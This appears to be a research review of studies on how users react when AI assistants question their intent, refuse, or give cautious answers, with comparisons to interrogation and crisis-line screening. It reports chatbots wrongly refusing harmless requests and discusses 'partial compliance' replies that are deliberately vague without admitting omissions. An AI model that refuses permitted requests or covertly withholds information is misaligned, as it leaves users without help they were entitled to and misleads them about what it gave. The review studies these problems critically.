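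Replications suggest that the effect is real but often modest. In a 2012 paper, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a register of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The replications largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel out what the principal gained from imposing the minimum.

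In a later version of the game, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players. This fits the idea that people mind a demand less when it doesn't single them out, which is also the reason for asking every crisis-line caller about suicide. But the minimum in that game also bound the principal, whereas an assistant that questions all its users doesn't have to explain itself to them.

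### Accusation and confession

In police interrogation, the suspicion is open and the pressure is high. *Interview and interrogation methods effects on confession accuracy* (Kelly, Redlich and colleagues, 2014) describes an "accusatorial" approach, used mainly in the United States and Canada, in which interrogators accuse, confront and psychologically manipulate suspects and don't allow denials. The alternative, "information-gathering", uses rapport and open questions to get the suspect's own version of events. Researchers compare both approaches with asking the suspect directly.

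Christian Meissner, one of Kelly's co-authors, led a 2014 review that included two meta-analyses. One covered five field studies of actual suspects, whose guilt researchers usually can't confirm. The other covered 12 laboratory experiments, in which researchers knew who was guilty. In a common design for these experiments, a researcher's accomplice persuades some participants to cheat on a task, and an interviewer then questions both those who cheated and those who didn't.

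In the field studies, suspects confessed more often under both accusatorial and information-gathering approaches than under direct questioning. In the experiments, accusatorial methods increased both true and false confessions compared with direct questioning. Information-gathering methods preserved or increased true confessions and produced fewer false ones than accusatorial methods did.

A later analysis with more experiments estimated that information-gathering multiplied the odds of a true confession by 2.43 compared with direct questioning (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 4.59). If half of the guilty participants confessed under direct questioning, about 71% would confess under information-gathering. Accusatorial methods got fewer true confessions than information-gathering, but that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.05). So the experiments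 don't show that accusation stops guilty people from confessing. The stronger objection to accusation is that innocent people confess too, which makes a confession weaker evidence of guilt.

A suspect under pressure may say whatever seems likely to end it, including a false confession. Someone who wants an answer from an assistant, like the nurse, has reason to give an innocent explanation instead, whether or not it is true. If pressure works similarly in both settings, an assistant that pressed harder would get more cover stories. The interrogation experiments didn't test this, since participants had no option of lying to get information.

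Accusatorial interrogation also combines several tactics, such as accusing the suspect, cutting off their denials and hinting at leniency. We can't tell from the meta-analyses how much of the harm came from the accusation alone. A single polite question from an assistant, such as "Why do you want to know?", should do less damage.

### What makes a question harmful

An accusation of a crime differs from a question about salary in at least three ways that could affect trust. It implies suspicion, the accuser may have the power to withhold something, and an honest answer may have consequences. The experiments provide evidence mainly about suspicion.

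Minson's gaming experiment is the best test of suspicion. The researchers changed only the wording and the behaviour in question, and ratings of the interviewer fell. But participants were imagining the interview, and they rated the interviewer instead of saying whether they felt accused. The explanation that they gave lower ratings because they felt suspected is therefore still an inference.

The effect of the asker's power to withhold something is also inferred, because that power stayed the same within each experiment. Hart's askers had nothing that their partners needed, while in Minson's experiments the iPod buyer could offer less money and the candidate could turn down the job. The two sets of experiments also differed in their topics, settings and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of power. A proper test would give half the participants the information they wanted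 whatever they said, and give it to the other half only after they had explained themselves.

The consequences of answering are harder to study, because people may fear different things from different audiences. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) propose that researchers who worry about false answers should specify which audience the person has in mind, how likely the person thinks that audience is to learn the answer, and what the person expects to happen then. Someone in crisis may not care what an assistant thinks of them but may be terrified that their mother or the police will find out, and rewording the question wouldn't remove that fear.

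The damage may also show up later in the conversation. *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census*, by Baum, Dietrich and colleagues, reports an experiment with 9,035 people showing that a question about citizenship can distort answers to later questions in the same survey. Fear of the government is an obvious explanation, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers varied the question and not the danger of answering it. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a parent who politely answers the question about intent, then leaves out that they were asleep when the child found the tablets.

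Fear of being caught can instead make people more honest. Minson and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Hanmer and others in which people were more likely to admit they hadn't voted if they thought someone would check. The experiment varied the risk of being caught lying, not the consequences of telling the truth, and an assistant usually can't create the same risk honestly. If it pretended it could check whether someone is a nurse, it would be deceiving the people whose trust it is trying to earn.

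## Experiments on AI assistants that question or refuse users

No published experiment appears to have compared asking users about their intent with refusing or answering cautiously when an AI assistant responds to a request. In the closest studies, a chatbot either asks people about their preferences or experiences when it has no reason to withhold anything, or declines requests without first giving people a chance to explain themselves.

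### Task questions can make people check less

Questions can also lead people to rely on an assistant too much. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or renting a flat in Chicago. Half got the assistant's recommendation at once, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

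In the smart lock scenario, a written brief required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person would rather install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it, and it then matched its recommendation to their answer. In two of each person's three decisions, the researchers planted a mistake that broke one of the requirements, such as recommending a mounting bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the brief. They then either asked for changes or said they would use the recommendation as it was.

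| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

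These differences were all statistically significant, some narrowly. But the two groups gave similar answers to three standard items about how much they trusted the assistant. A developer who measured only general trust would have missed that the questions changed how people used the answers. Yet 81% of the people who got questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more. They may have meant only that answer and not the assistant in general, or they may just have agreed with a flattering statement.

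The questions raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 points for flawed ones, so they didn't make people any better at telling good advice from bad.

Some of that acceptance was reasonable because the recommendations now matched people's preferences. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of decisions to 11%, so the rise from 39% to 52% is larger than the increase in missed mistakes. People named the planted mistake in 30% of flawed recommendations after questions and 38% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

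A comparison within the questioned group is more convincing. Each decision had three parts, and the assistant asked about only two. People named the mistake 23% of the time when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it was in the part it hadn't. They seem to have treated a topic as settled once they had answered a question about it. Alternatively, seeing their own choice in the text may have made it look right, and Zheng and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

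In the painkiller example, a parent who has answered "Which painkiller is it, and is this about an adult or a child?" may think the assistant now has the facts and not notice that its advice assumes weaker tablets than the ones on the floor. The assistant can reduce this risk by stating its assumptions next to the advice, for example "This is for 500 mg tablets. Check the packet."

The participants had little reason to check carefully because their purchases were imaginary, whereas a frightened parent has far more reason to check but less time to do it.

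These results don't carry over to intent questions, because nobody had to justify wanting a smart lock, and every reply improved the recommendation. Only 17% agreed that answering the questions took extra effort. A nurse who feels suspected might check the assistant's answer more carefully or ignore it. So an intent question could reduce reliance on the assistant where a task question increases it, but nobody has tested this.

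### Five replies and two motives

The guardrail study *Let Them Down Easy!* comes closest to testing how people react when an assistant doubts their intentions. Its 480 American participants each asked four chatbots two questions apiece, which produced 3,840 rated replies. The researchers gave participants a motive for every question. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. The participants then read a reply the researchers had prepared and rated it from 1 to 7.

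The averages below follow from the paper's regression results:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

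Partially compliant answers gave general information about the topic without the details someone would need to act on it. Compared with full answers, they lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, while flat refusals lowered it by 3.45. They also raised frustration less than half as much as flat refusals did.

When participants rated whether a reply was ethically appropriate, the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. People liked full answers best, including those who were supposed to be planning a crime.

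The coefficients in the paper's more detailed model, added together, do suggest that people with harmless motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a flat refusal than people with malicious ones. The two groups were equally satisfied after partial compliance. The paper concludes that malicious users react worse to refusals, but it bases this on only some of the coefficients, leaving out a separate penalty of 0.8 points that applies when the chatbot turns down a harmless request. If the full sum is right, flat refusals annoy harmless users like the nurse more than malicious ones.

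From these results, *Let Them Down Easy!* argues that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. User satisfaction alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the damage a reply can do depends heavily on the user's motive, and developers shouldn't aim to satisfy someone planning arson. The paper also acknowledges that detecting intent accurately would still be valuable, because it would direct refusals at the right people. Asking users about their intent is one way to try to detect it, but none of the five replies included such a question.

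The results also call for caution because the participants were acting. Someone told to imagine that they want to blackmail a relative probably still rates a chatbot much as they normally would, which would make motives look less important than they are. The researchers couldn't check whether people stayed in role. Participants also had nothing to fear, unlike a person with a real secret.

The requests were also unusually harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" People may be more forgiving when an assistant declines to say how many tablets are dangerous, because they can see why it might hesitate.

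### Whether a vague answer is honest

Partial compliance did well in that experiment, but its definition is troubling. The researchers asked for replies that appear cooperative but are "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that anything is missing. A nurse who received one might think the assistant had told them everything it could.

Participants rated these replies about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason (4.41 vs. 4.25), even though the assistant acknowledged holding something back only in the refusals. People can't judge how open an assistant is about what it leaves out if they don't know it left anything out. The transparency ratings may partly reflect how much people liked the reply.

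A cautious answer can still give specific instructions, as the one to the painkiller question does, and the assistant can tell the user that it has left something out.

It is unclear how openly admitting to a refusal would affect users' satisfaction. Redirection, which openly declines and then offers related information, scored only 2.78 for satisfaction. Users may have disliked the admission, or they may have disliked how little they got, since the study's example of redirection offers only "general resources" on a safer topic. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same partial answer and telling only half of them what it leaves out.

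Further studies would also need to follow people for longer, since each participant saw partial compliance only once, in a short online study. Someone who later finds out that an assistant has been giving them deliberately vague answers may trust it less than if it had refused. Developers who use safe completion, which trains models to give the safe part of an answer, have to decide whether the answer should also include a note of what was left out.

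*Let Them Down Easy!* tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they didn't often choose partial compliance on their own, using it less than the other ways of holding back. Reward models, which score replies during a language model's training, often ranked it last. All of these models are now old, so current assistants may behave differently.

### Explaining a refusal

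Librarians who explain why they are asking hope to cause less offence. An assistant can also explain why it is refusing, but this may stop helping if it happens often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with an AI system's replies. Some answers were correct and some were false. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group.

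Half of the groups that saw refusals got only a statement that the system couldn't answer. The other half also got a short reason, either that the system hadn't found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. When there were two refusals, the reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

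The experiment can't show why the benefit shrank. Perhaps people who got four refusals began to read the stock reasons as excuses because they saw each one twice. If so, an assistant that introduces every question about tablets with "I ask everyone who mentions this" might reassure the nurse on the first night but irritate them by the fifth. Giving a reason improved the ratings, but even the better-received refusals scored under 2 out of 5.

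Refusing didn't change what people thought of the system overall. At the end, they rated it on 13 items, including how trustworthy and competent it seemed, and the groups gave nearly the same ratings. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. People were clearly unhappy with individual refusals, so an overall rating can fail to reflect bad moments in a conversation.

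Participants also rated the system's answers as equally accurate whether or not it had refused other questions, so admitting that it didn't know some things did not increase their confidence in the answers it did give.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they could tell that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. This finding should worry developers most. If a developer chose how to respond to the painkiller question by user satisfaction alone, a confident wrong number could score higher than an honest refusal, and might well outscore a clarifying question too.

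These refusals were about missing knowledge, though, and didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. "I couldn't find enough information" puts the fault with the system, while "I can't help because this could be used to hurt someone" may sound like criticism of the user. Nahar and colleagues didn't test safety refusals or requests for clarification. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that some users say they would prefer to be asked for clarification before being refused.

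### Chatbots that ask "why"

Researchers increasingly use chatbots as interviewers, and one experiment compares "why" questions with other kinds. For *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues had 64 people talk to a chatbot about stress caused by technology. The chatbot gave each person only one kind of follow-up question:

| Kind of follow-up | Example |
|---|---|
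| Descriptive | "Can you describe in detail what you were doing when you felt stressed?" |
| Request for an example | "Can you give me a recent example?" |
| Clarifying | "Can you clarify what that means to you?" |
| Explanatory | "Why do you believe that technology can be stressful?" |

"Why" questions got the worst answers. These were less relevant than answers to requests for examples or clarification, and less specific and less clear than answers to descriptive questions or requests for examples. Asking for a recent example worked best overall. If someone asks an assistant about tablets, "What's happened today?" may therefore reveal more about their reasons than "Why do you ask?"

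People didn't seem to mind the "why" questions much. They found them more repetitive than the clarifying questions (6.3 versus 4.6 out of 7), but not measurably more intrusive or less pleasant to answer. The reply counts don't suggest that "why" questions drove people away, though participants could end each chat at any time by saying goodbye. The 16 people who got "why" questions sent the most replies, 404 in total, compared with 228 from the people asked for examples. These longer chats may be why the questions felt repetitive.

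This is the best evidence so far that people tolerate being asked "why" by a chatbot, but it isn't strong. With 16 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in intrusiveness only if the difference was at least about one standard deviation. The chatbot asked why technology is stressful, so people were explaining an opinion they had just given. They had also agreed to be interviewed and didn't need anything from the chatbot. People requesting information would be more surprised to be asked why.

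Other studies suggest that people accept questions from an AI system that is openly an interviewer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were talking to an AI rated it polite, clear and impartial. They rated its compassion lower, but still above the middle of the scale. The length of the interview may also matter. In a small follow-up to *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), people who took a shorter survey with an AI interviewer remembered it more fondly than those who took a longer one.

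People are less tolerant when they have asked for one thing and get another. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) tested several styles of chatbot feedback, including some that challenged the user. One participant complained, "I did not need a lesson on spending", and others called the chatbot rude. Someone who asks for a number and gets a question about their motives may have a similar complaint. The study tested feedback rather than questions, so it is only weak evidence for this, but its participants wanted something from the chatbot, as the nurse did and people in an interview do not.

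### Telling a machine something private

An assistant might have an advantage over a person when it asks something sensitive, because people may not expect a machine to judge them. The best-known evidence predates modern chatbots. Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, and told some that it ran automatically and others that a person was operating it. People who thought it ran automatically reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

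That study is now mostly of historical interest. Its participants weren't asking the interviewer for information, so the interviewer had nothing to withhold. The study also took place when few people had typed their secrets into a commercial chatbot and wondered who could read them.

More recent results are less encouraging. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants were most willing to disclose private information to a doctor face to face (an average rating of 4.78), less willing with a doctor who was typing (4.23), and least willing with a chatbot (3.85). They didn't feel less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

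The gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor could be due to chance, so part of the problem may be typing itself, no matter who is replying. But many participants doubted that the typing doctor was human. When asked whether they had been chatting with a machine, the typing-doctor group's average answer was 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people would rather type their secrets to a doctor or a chatbot.

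The study also measured what people thought they would do, whereas Lucas and colleagues observed people talking. Its participants had no symptoms to hide and no real doctor to face, and the experiments on sensitive questions found that people are often wrong about how a conversation will feel. Someone who says they would never tell a chatbot about hearing voices might do so late at night.

When asked whether there were topics they would rather disclose to a chatbot or to a human, 14 of the 64 participants in the interview experiment said they found it easier to tell the chatbot, 6 preferred a human, and 44 saw little difference. Those who preferred the chatbot mostly said that it wouldn't judge them. Those who preferred a human mentioned the chatbot's lack of empathy and what might happen to their data. One told Jacobsen and colleagues that a person might eventually forget, but "a chatbot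 will never forget".

These answers suggest that a machine may reduce people's fear of being judged but increase their fear of what happens to their information, which would reconcile the old and new findings. In the survey reported in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that could identify them. That makes sense if they worry more about who might find out than about being judged by the chatbot.

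*Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* (2026) argues that students may find it easier to confide in a chatbot because it is always available, shows no visible reaction and has a non-punitive tone. An assistant could lose this advantage by asking about intent. If it asks "Why do you want to know?", the person may feel judged and also worry about who will see the answer. "Are you thinking about suicide?" sounds less judgemental, but it may make that worry stronger for someone in crisis.

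Making an assistant warmer may not solve this. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026) reports that people in emotionally engaging conversations felt closer to an AI partner than to human partners, but only when it was labelled as human. The AI's replies also contained more self-disclosure than the humans' replies, and people felt closer to partners who disclosed more. An assistant can't honestly use either method, because it would have to pretend to be a person or make up a personal history. It can honestly tell people who might read the conversation, which addresses a fear that may be stronger when they are talking to a machine.

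### What a direct test would need

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies how models refuse and says that user studies still need to test how refusal styles affect trust, shame and whether people feel supported.

A direct test could use real requests that carry a little danger, such as which houseplants are poisonous to cats or how to open a locked filing cabinet. Researchers would recruit people who actually want the answer and randomly give each of them one of five replies:

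- A cautious answer
- An intent question, with the answer held back until the person replies
- The same cautious answer followed by the intent question
- A task question of about the same length as the intent question
- A flat refusal

If people felt accused only when the assistant held back the answer, the withholding would be the cause, and the assistant could fix the problem by answering first. If they felt just as accused when the question came after the answer, the cause would be the suspicion itself. The task question would control for the extra step.

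Besides collecting ratings, researchers would measure how much people said about their situation afterwards and count how many left. They could detect lies by giving some participants a purpose to hide, though that would bring back some of the problems of role-play.

The experiment would have to be larger than any refusal experiment described here, the biggest of which had 599 people. If 10% of people left after a task question and 15% left after an intent question, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group, or about 3,400 across all groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

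Researchers also couldn't ethically randomly assign flat refusals to people in crisis, or to parents whose child may have swallowed something. The results would therefore apply best to people like the nurse and the novelist, for whom a refusal is annoying but not dangerous.

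## Surveys and interviews: what people say about being questioned, misread or refused

In several recent surveys and interview studies, people who use chatbots for emotional support seem to mind a question about their purpose less than a reply that wrongly guesses it. However, hardly anyone in these studies describes an assistant asking "Why do you want to know?" Most complaints are about refusals and referrals, and a few people say which questions they would have preferred.

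### When the assistant guesses wrong

*Beyond the Single Turn* has the most detailed accounts. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever been refused while seeking support, so the most vivid accounts come from a few people.

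One man, aged 66 or over, told a chatbot that a single drink now makes him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for, and that he should speak to a doctor. He said he no longer felt supported, and wasn't sure what "they" would do with the information, because "they don't seem to be on your side anymore".

A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her, "I can't break curses for you," and offered to talk about fiction instead. She found such replies insulting and thought the system was judging her religious practice by Western norms.

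These stories weaken the case for inferring intent silently. Inference spares people an awkward question only if the guess is right or they never learn it was wrong, and a refusal often reveals the guess. The woman could tell that ChatGPT had taken her for someone who wanted a curse broken. She felt as insulted as if it had accused her of something, and it hadn't asked what she meant.

Other users took refusals as rejection. One man thought of ChatGPT as a friend and felt he was losing that friend. Another wanted help during an online argument and felt "kind of betrayed", although he knew it was a machine with safety rules. A woman who used chatbots for companionship said she felt ashamed the first time one refused her. One therapist expected someone already depressed to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper on the harm of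 abrupt refusals, quotes similar complaints from earlier research, including one about having to "fight with AI to get empathy".

Some people later changed their minds. The man who felt he was losing a friend eventually decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, though he also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a crisis centre. The survey results are also milder than the interviews. Participants rated the psychological effect of refusals that the researchers had adapted from news stories and Reddit posts, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to neutral, even though the researchers acknowledge that their examples were mostly bad experiences. But opinions varied widely, and participants were rating refusals that had happened to other people, which are easier to be calm about.

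### Questions that users and clinicians suggested

Two of the six users wanted the chatbot to ask for clarification before refusing. The woman who had asked about the prayer said the chatbot should "ask what somebody means", and compared this to politely asking someone's pronouns. The man who had mentioned his drinking suggested that it admit it was unsure and then say, "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" He said this wouldn't make him feel unsafe.

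Neither of them suggested asking "why". The man's version is a reflection with a short question attached, so he could correct it without defending himself. The comparison with pronouns also fits, because people ask about pronouns to treat someone properly, and no honest answer gets that person into trouble.

A therapist in the study was willing to ask about purpose more directly. She understood why a chatbot had refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine, but said that in a clinic she would ask, "what are you seeking from this?" The person's landlord might have offered to waive the rent in exchange for the drug, in which case they need help with the rent. Asking about intent is useful here, but the therapist presumably wouldn't tell the client where to buy methamphetamine whatever they said, so the client has less to gain by lying.

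A trainee psychologist described how clinicians assess the level of danger when someone mentions suicide. They ask whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out, and has tried that method before. Each "yes" raises concern. Clinicians may also ask the person to rate their intent from one (they don't intend to do it at all) to five (an attempt is under way). An assistant could use the answers to decide whether to suggest calling a friend or urge the person to ring the emergency services now. These safety questions make sense only once someone has mentioned suicide, and would be out of place with a nurse who has looked up a dose.

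These findings count against a blanket rule that an assistant should never ask about intent. Asking "why" can sound like an accusation, but such a rule would also exclude the gentler questions that these users and clinicians wanted.

But the users were comparing a question with the refusal they had received. The man who mentioned his drinking would presumably have been happiest if the chatbot had just talked about alcohol and ageing. His complaint is a good reason for an assistant to ask before it refuses, but not before it gives an answer that would be safe anyway.

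### The complaint about "camouflage"

The woman who felt ashamed by her first refusal now prefers flat refusals to soft ones, which steer the conversation to another topic. She said she has learned to recognise their stock phrases, even in paragraphs that seem to continue the conversation. She called soft refusals "camouflaged" and said they pollute the voice that is supposed to support her. With a flat refusal, at least she knows that something she said has set off the safety system.

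This seems to contradict the guardrail experiment, in which people were about twice as satisfied with partial compliance as with flat refusals. She may have been talking about something else, because *Beyond the Single Turn* mainly uses "soft refusal" for a change of topic, whereas partial compliance stays on the topic but leaves out details. People in the experiment didn't much like redirection either. But she described stock phrases in an apparently normal reply, which could fit partial compliance too, so the difference in definitions may not be the whole explanation.

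How long someone has used chatbots probably matters too, since people who saw partial compliance only once had no chance to learn to spot it. The woman herself said that soft refusals can feel gentler to people who are new to chatbots. She and the participants could both be right about different stages of use.

She also depends on the chatbot far more than they did. She manages a disability by spending a lot of time with chatbots and saving her energy for the people she can see. Her conversations became very personal after a parent died, and she said without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". If its manner suddenly changes, she loses some of the company she relies on, while a participant told to ask about vaccines lost only part of an answer.

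One person's complaint doesn't outweigh thousands of ratings, but it describes a harm that a single rating can't capture. She did like that Replika, a companion chatbot, says it is "still learning" how to talk about some topics, which blames the system instead of the user. But this is honest only if the system is learning. If the developer has decided that the chatbot will never discuss a topic, a regular user will eventually notice that it isn't learning to.

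### When the person asking can call the police

Callers to crisis lines may fear a question because of what the listener can do with the answer. Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for transgender people, published research on this fear in 2024. *The Problem with 988*, by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, is based on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited survey respondents by email, text, social media and word of mouth. They used quotas to ensure that at least half of the respondents were people of colour and at least half had contacted a crisis line in the past five years. About half (106) were trans. We can't infer from this sample how common these views are among callers in general.

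Seventy-five respondents said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in future. Of these, 66 (88%) said one reason was that they did not want to deal with emergency responders, including the police. Those 66 were 31% of everyone who took the survey, a large share for a service that depends on people calling.

Callers described in interviews how this fear affects what they say. One called the safety questions "this gate that you have to pass in order to receive the help". Another starts calls by denying any danger, even when actively suicidal, so that the hotline won't send the police. This caller then has to sound in just the "right amount" of danger, or the operator may not take the call seriously. A third, who self-harmed as a way of coping, didn't mention it because they expected the operator to assume they were suicidal.

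The 988 Lifeline's rule of asking everyone does nothing to reduce these callers' fear of what will happen if they say yes. Their main complaint is not that operators singled them out.

A peer support specialist interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* said that when they have to report that a client is suicidal, the client may decide not to tell them anything again. The specialist hoped that a person could repair the relationship in a way that an AI perhaps couldn't. Another professional tells all her patients in advance that she must act if she thinks they are going to kill themselves. Some patients may tell her less as a result, but they know the rule before they decide what to tell her.

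Even the callers who disliked safety questions wanted operators to ask other questions. Several wanted to hear "What do you need?" One thought "How long have you been feeling this way?" was a normal question, but found questions about past suicide attempts useless and upsetting. Another suggested letting callers opt out of the safety questions, but an operator might then not learn that someone had already taken an overdose.

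Trans Lifeline campaigns against emergency interventions without consent and helped fund the research, so it isn't a neutral judge of 988. The 988 Lifeline defends these interventions as part of a life-saving service and says that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. Leigh and colleagues think the true figure is much higher, citing a study in which crisis lines sent the police on an average of 3.6% of calls in the 21 states that reported this. But that study also covered crisis lines outside the 988 network, and a few states with high rates pulled up the average. The median was 2.0%, so these figures don't show that 988's number is wrong.

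The callers' accounts also seem to conflict with Gould's interviews, in which nearly all the suicidal callers said 988 had helped them. Both can be true, because a study of callers leaves out people too frightened to call.

Leigh and colleagues also object to safety questions on the grounds that professionals' assessments predicted suicide no better than guessing in a meta-analysis of 50 years of research. The same objection applies to the trainee's method of grading danger. The finding is a good reason not to treat someone's score as a forecast, but a counsellor who asks about a plan may also learn what to do next, such as asking a relative to take the tablets away.

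### Why people take these fears to a chatbot

Some people turn to chatbots partly to avoid the reactions they expect from other people. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. About half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year. When asked why they used AI, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that if a hospital admitted them, nobody would watch their husband, who has Alzheimer's.

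Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, found similar fears in written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. A third were afraid that other people would judge them. One had asked a chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman has undiagnosed bipolar", but was asking about their own condition. If the chatbot had asked "Is this about you?", it might have learned something useful, but it would also have taken away the third-person wording that made the question easier to ask. The chatbot could instead answer the question as written and let the person say it is about them when they are ready.

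An intent question could therefore bring back the judgement that these people came to a chatbot to avoid. But they don't want it to keep quiet and agree with them either. Varadarajan and colleagues asked how important seven qualities were in an AI that gives emotional support:

| Quality | Average importance (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Honest about uncertainty and its limitations | 4.46 |
| Open about the limits of privacy | 4.34 |
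| Gives practical guidance | 4.31 |
| Pushes back respectfully when needed | 4.21 |
| Notices when I am in a crisis | 4.16 |
| Asks what kind of help I want | 4.07 |
| Responds with fitting warmth | 3.99 |

On average, people rated the task question "What kind of help do you want?" as very important, even though it ranked near the bottom. Openness about privacy scored high, which supports letting people know who might see their answers.

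The participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Their favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. They disagreed most about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

Two of the other replies included questions. In one, the AI asks a few questions about safety and context before suggesting resources that fit the person's situation. In the other, it asks what kind of help the person wants and keeps talking while it offers options. Varadarajan and colleagues grouped these two with a reply that just continues the conversation, and compared the group's average rank with that of the three replies that immediately offer resources or human contact. People with no recent suicidal thoughts ranked the immediate offers 1.30 places higher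 on average. The gap was 0.54 places for people with recent suicidal thoughts and 0.07 for those with at least two signs of risk.

The people at highest risk liked the idea of more conversation about as much as an immediate referral. This is a reason to doubt that questions mainly put off the people who most need help. It doesn't show that they want questions in particular, because one of the three conversational replies doesn't include any.

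### What people say and what they do

Stated preferences can be a poor guide to behaviour. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, most people whose AI had suggested professional or crisis support thought it should (80% in the paper's table, but 97.9% in its text). But people who got such suggestions more often were not measurably more likely to say they had contacted a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were less popular, but people who got them more often were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). The survey can't show that the suggestions caused this, since people with supportive friends may be more likely to mention those friends to a chatbot.

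Nobody in Ajmani and colleagues' study reported contacting a helpline after talking to the AI, even when it kept recommending one. One person became frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. This doesn't mean helplines don't work, since Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that they reduce immediate risk for people who call, and only four of the 53 participants said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the AI.

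People may be just as wrong about which questions they would welcome. The man who suggested "Am I right?" was imagining an assistant that misunderstood him once, and he might tire of hearing the question every evening.

All these studies also rely on volunteers, who mostly described events from memory. Ajmani and colleagues found their participants through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and 79% were satisfied with the AI conversation they described. Someone who gave up on chatbots after one insulting reply may have had less reason to take part, but people with a grievance may have been keener to talk about refusals. Chat logs would show whether people really say more after a question like "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?", but none of these researchers collected any from their participants.

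## Developers' rules and tests of AI models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, covers requests that could serve an illicit purpose when the user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out helping. In these cases, the assistant should usually assume good intentions and help. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse, although some chatbot users would rather explain what they mean than get a refusal.

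### A ban on asking in order to refuse

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should calculate it (about 4.2 cubic metres) and add a brief safety note. It should not refuse or ask whether the user intends to build the bomb. But if the user asks for help building such a bomb and wants to be sure of buying enough explosives, the assistant should refuse to calculate the volume.

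OpenAI's reason for refusing to tell a bomber the volume of a sphere is that helping someone who has revealed a harmful plan would implicitly endorse the plan. The refusal doesn't keep dangerous information from the bomber, since anyone can look up the volume of a sphere.

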